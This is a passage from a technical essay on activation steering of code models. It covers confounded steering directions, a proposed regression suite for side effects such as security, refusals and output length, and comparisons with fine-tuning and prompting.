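In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, Rahman, Guha and Menon deliberately changed which language or library a model used, which an intervention meant to improve correctness might change by accident. They tested five pairs of options, such as Python and C++, PyTorch and TensorFlow, or the plotting libraries Matplotlib and Seaborn. They used half of the prompts to choose which layer to steer and the other half for testing. The three models were easier to steer toward common options than toward rare ones, and CodeGemma-7B often switched almost completely.

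The researchers pushed CodeGemma toward a particular plotting library at strengths from 1 to 4.5. More programs used the intended library as the strength rose, but beyond a moderate level the output became repetitive or incomplete. They did not measure correctness, which could have fallen before the damage was visible in the text.

A correctness direction can pick up a language preference from its training data. In one of the test sets discussed earlier, Qwen3-Coder passed 41.7% of tasks in Python and 24.0% in C++. With equal numbers of tasks in each language, Python would account for 63% of the passing programs and 43% of the failing ones. Even if passing and failing programs had identical activations within each language, the difference of means would be

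d = 0.20 × (mean for Python − mean for C++)

Steering with α = 5 would then add the whole average difference between the two languages and nothing related to correctness. Computing d separately within each language and averaging the results would remove this bias. The same bias can arise from libraries, program length or any other property that is more common among passing programs.

### A regression suite for a coding lever

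Software developers use regression tests to check that a change has not broken working code. A similar suite for a steered code model would run the same prompts with and without steering and cover at least seven areas.

| Area | What to run | Sign of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Other languages | Tasks in languages left out when finding the direction | Lower pass rate, or code in the wrong language |
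| Security | Functional tests and security analysis of the same programs | Fewer programs that are both correct and secure |
| Instruction following | Requests for a particular library, format or limited edit | More ignored instructions |
| Refusals | Harmful and harmless requests, in plain and unusual wording | More harmful compliance, or more needless refusals |
| Explanations | Questions about code with known answers | Wrong, missing or much longer explanations |
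| Code length | Programs that pass with and without steering | More code for the same function, or more unfinished output |
| Long sessions | Whole tasks with many edits and tool calls | Repetition, lost instructions or fewer finished tasks |

The security check needs to test whether code works as well as whether it is secure, because Yan and Yao's safety steering made some programs safer but incorrect. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* describes an evaluation of steered code that measures both, using two static analysers, CodeQL and Sonar, for security. Instruction following needs its own check because Rahman and colleagues' steering sometimes overrode an explicit request for a library.

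Output length is easy to measure and can reveal a problem early. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method for steering toward compassion lengthened replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high strength. Long sessions need to be tested from start to finish because a steered model reads its own earlier output, so a small change in one edit can affect later ones.

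The suite should use the exact strength and gate planned for deployment. A gate trained only on programming tasks may fire unpredictably on a question about cooking or a request the model should refuse, so the engineer should record how often it fires on each type of prompt.

Finding no damage in a small test is weak evidence that steering is harmless. If steering breaks none of n randomly chosen tasks that worked before, the 95% upper limit on the true break rate is about 3/n, or 3% for 100 tasks and 1% for 300. Running seven independent checks at the usual 5% significance level also gives a 30% chance of at least one false alarm. An engineer should therefore set the largest acceptable loss in each area beforehand and repeat any failed check on new prompts. The tests should also include steering along random directions of the same length as a control.

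### Side effects of fine-tuning and prompting

The alternatives to steering also have side effects, so its supporters can object that judging it by this suite is unfair. *SoK* (2026), a review of secure code generation, concludes that steering-like methods can disturb what a program is meant to do, but that security training can also weaken a model's general ability to write working code. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, the fine-tuned model also gave harmful answers outside programming, although the steered model did so more often overall.

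Xu and colleagues found the same trade-off between preference and utility for steering, fine-tuning of selected weights and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights. They write the change each method makes to a layer's output as

Δh = m₁ΔW·h + m₂Δb

Here h is the layer's input, ΔW and Δb are changes to its weights and offset, and m₁ and m₂ set their strengths. Constant steering uses only the Δb term, so it adds the same vector to every state. Fine-tuning can also use the ΔW term, which lets the change depend on the input. In principle, fine-tuning can therefore avoid affecting unrelated prompts, while constant steering can't, but the measured curves for the two methods had much the same shape.

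Prompting doesn't change the weights or add a vector, so the model still computes all its activations from text. It can still do harm, as when Yan and Yao's security hints reduced correctness. But a developer can read a prompt and see what it is meant to do, which is harder with a vector of several thousand numbers.

A fair comparison of prompting, fine-tuning and changing a feature would adjust each method to give the same improvement on the target, then run the same tests for side effects. If each method raises the pass rate by three points, the developer can choose the one that does the least harm to other tasks. At default settings, one method may have more side effects only because it changes the model's behavior more. The side effects of prompting and fine-tuning are a reason to test those methods as thoroughly as feature changes, but they don't make the side effects of changing a feature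 any smaller.
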